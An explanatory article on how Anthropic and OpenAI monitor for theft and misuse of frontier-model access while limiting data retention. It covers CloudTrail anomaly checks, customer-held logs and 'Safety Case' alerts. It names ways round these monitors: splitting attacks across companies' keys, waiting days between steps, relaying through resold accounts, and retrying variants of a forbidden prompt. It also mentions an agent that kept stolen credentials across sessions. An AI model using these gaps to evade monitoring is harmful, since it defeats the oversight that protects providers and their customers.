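Monitoring for unusual use compares an account's current activity with its past activity. Requests from a new country, use of an expensive model or traffic outside office hours may suggest theft. Customers can do some of this monitoring themselves. For example, Claude Platform on AWS, like Bedrock, records activity in CloudTrail (InfoQ, 2026). These records help when a thief connects from an unusual address or at an unusual time, but a careful thief may avoid both.

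The content of the requests can reveal more, particularly over time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in such an operation may look harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. A filter that checks each request but keeps no record cannot count the attempts.

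Many banks, hospitals and law firms had bought Claude on the condition that Anthropic kept nothing, an arrangement called zero data retention. The 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June ended that arrangement for Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic said no employee could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers could open them in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter would record each access.

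Customers objected mainly to where the data went and who could read it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that regulated companies would have had to notify their own customers about a new data holder and rework contracts. Some also hold legal or drug-safety material that only specially cleared staff may see. Anthropic had expected trouble and, in a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, called the policy a real risk to the business, especially if competitors did not follow.

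On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data. Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1 and opened a public beta in late November.

Anthropic's system keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, but the customer holds them and can store them in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated software scans them for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials. If it finds a pattern, it creates an alert for the customer's security staff, called a "Safety Case", that contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the system and the data stays in Amazon's environment, though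 Amazon's staff cannot read it either.

This arrangement suits credential theft well because software can detect unusual activity on a key, and the customer can find out whether a contractor has simply started a new project. The alert goes to the customer's security team instead of whichever address is on the account, but someone on the team has to be available to read it. A theft that costs $125,000 an hour will be over before a small team returns from a weekend.

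A scan of one company's storage can connect sessions and accounts only within that company. If a thief spreads an attack over keys from 20 companies, each store holds a twentieth of it. Anthropic might connect the alerts, but it has not explained how much detail they contain. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has also not disclosed how long a period each scan covers, which matters if an attacker waits days between steps.

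The design also relies on the customer's honesty. If a reseller got an account with these safeguards, the detailed alert would go to the reseller. Anthropic would still receive its own alert and could suspend the account, but it would have less evidence for answering an appeal. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organizations, and this screening has to partly replace reading the traffic.

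Customers who hold the stored conversations also have to protect them from the thief. An intruder who has taken over a company's cloud account might try to read or delete the conversations, which could be worth more than the model access. A company can reduce this risk by keeping them in a separate account with different administrators.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. That solved their compliance problem but meant losing the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called necessary in June.

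The privacy promise also has exceptions and drawbacks. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that Anthropic may keep content for up to two years when its safety systems flag it, even under a zero-retention arrangement. It is unclear how this fits with a system in which Anthropic cannot open flagged data. Customers also give up some features, including processing large batches of requests. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

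OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also stores content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, and that customers may choose to share content when they appeal. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its filters flag. A customer suspected of reselling access could in principle lose zero retention this way, but a relay operator who receives the notice could move the traffic to another account.
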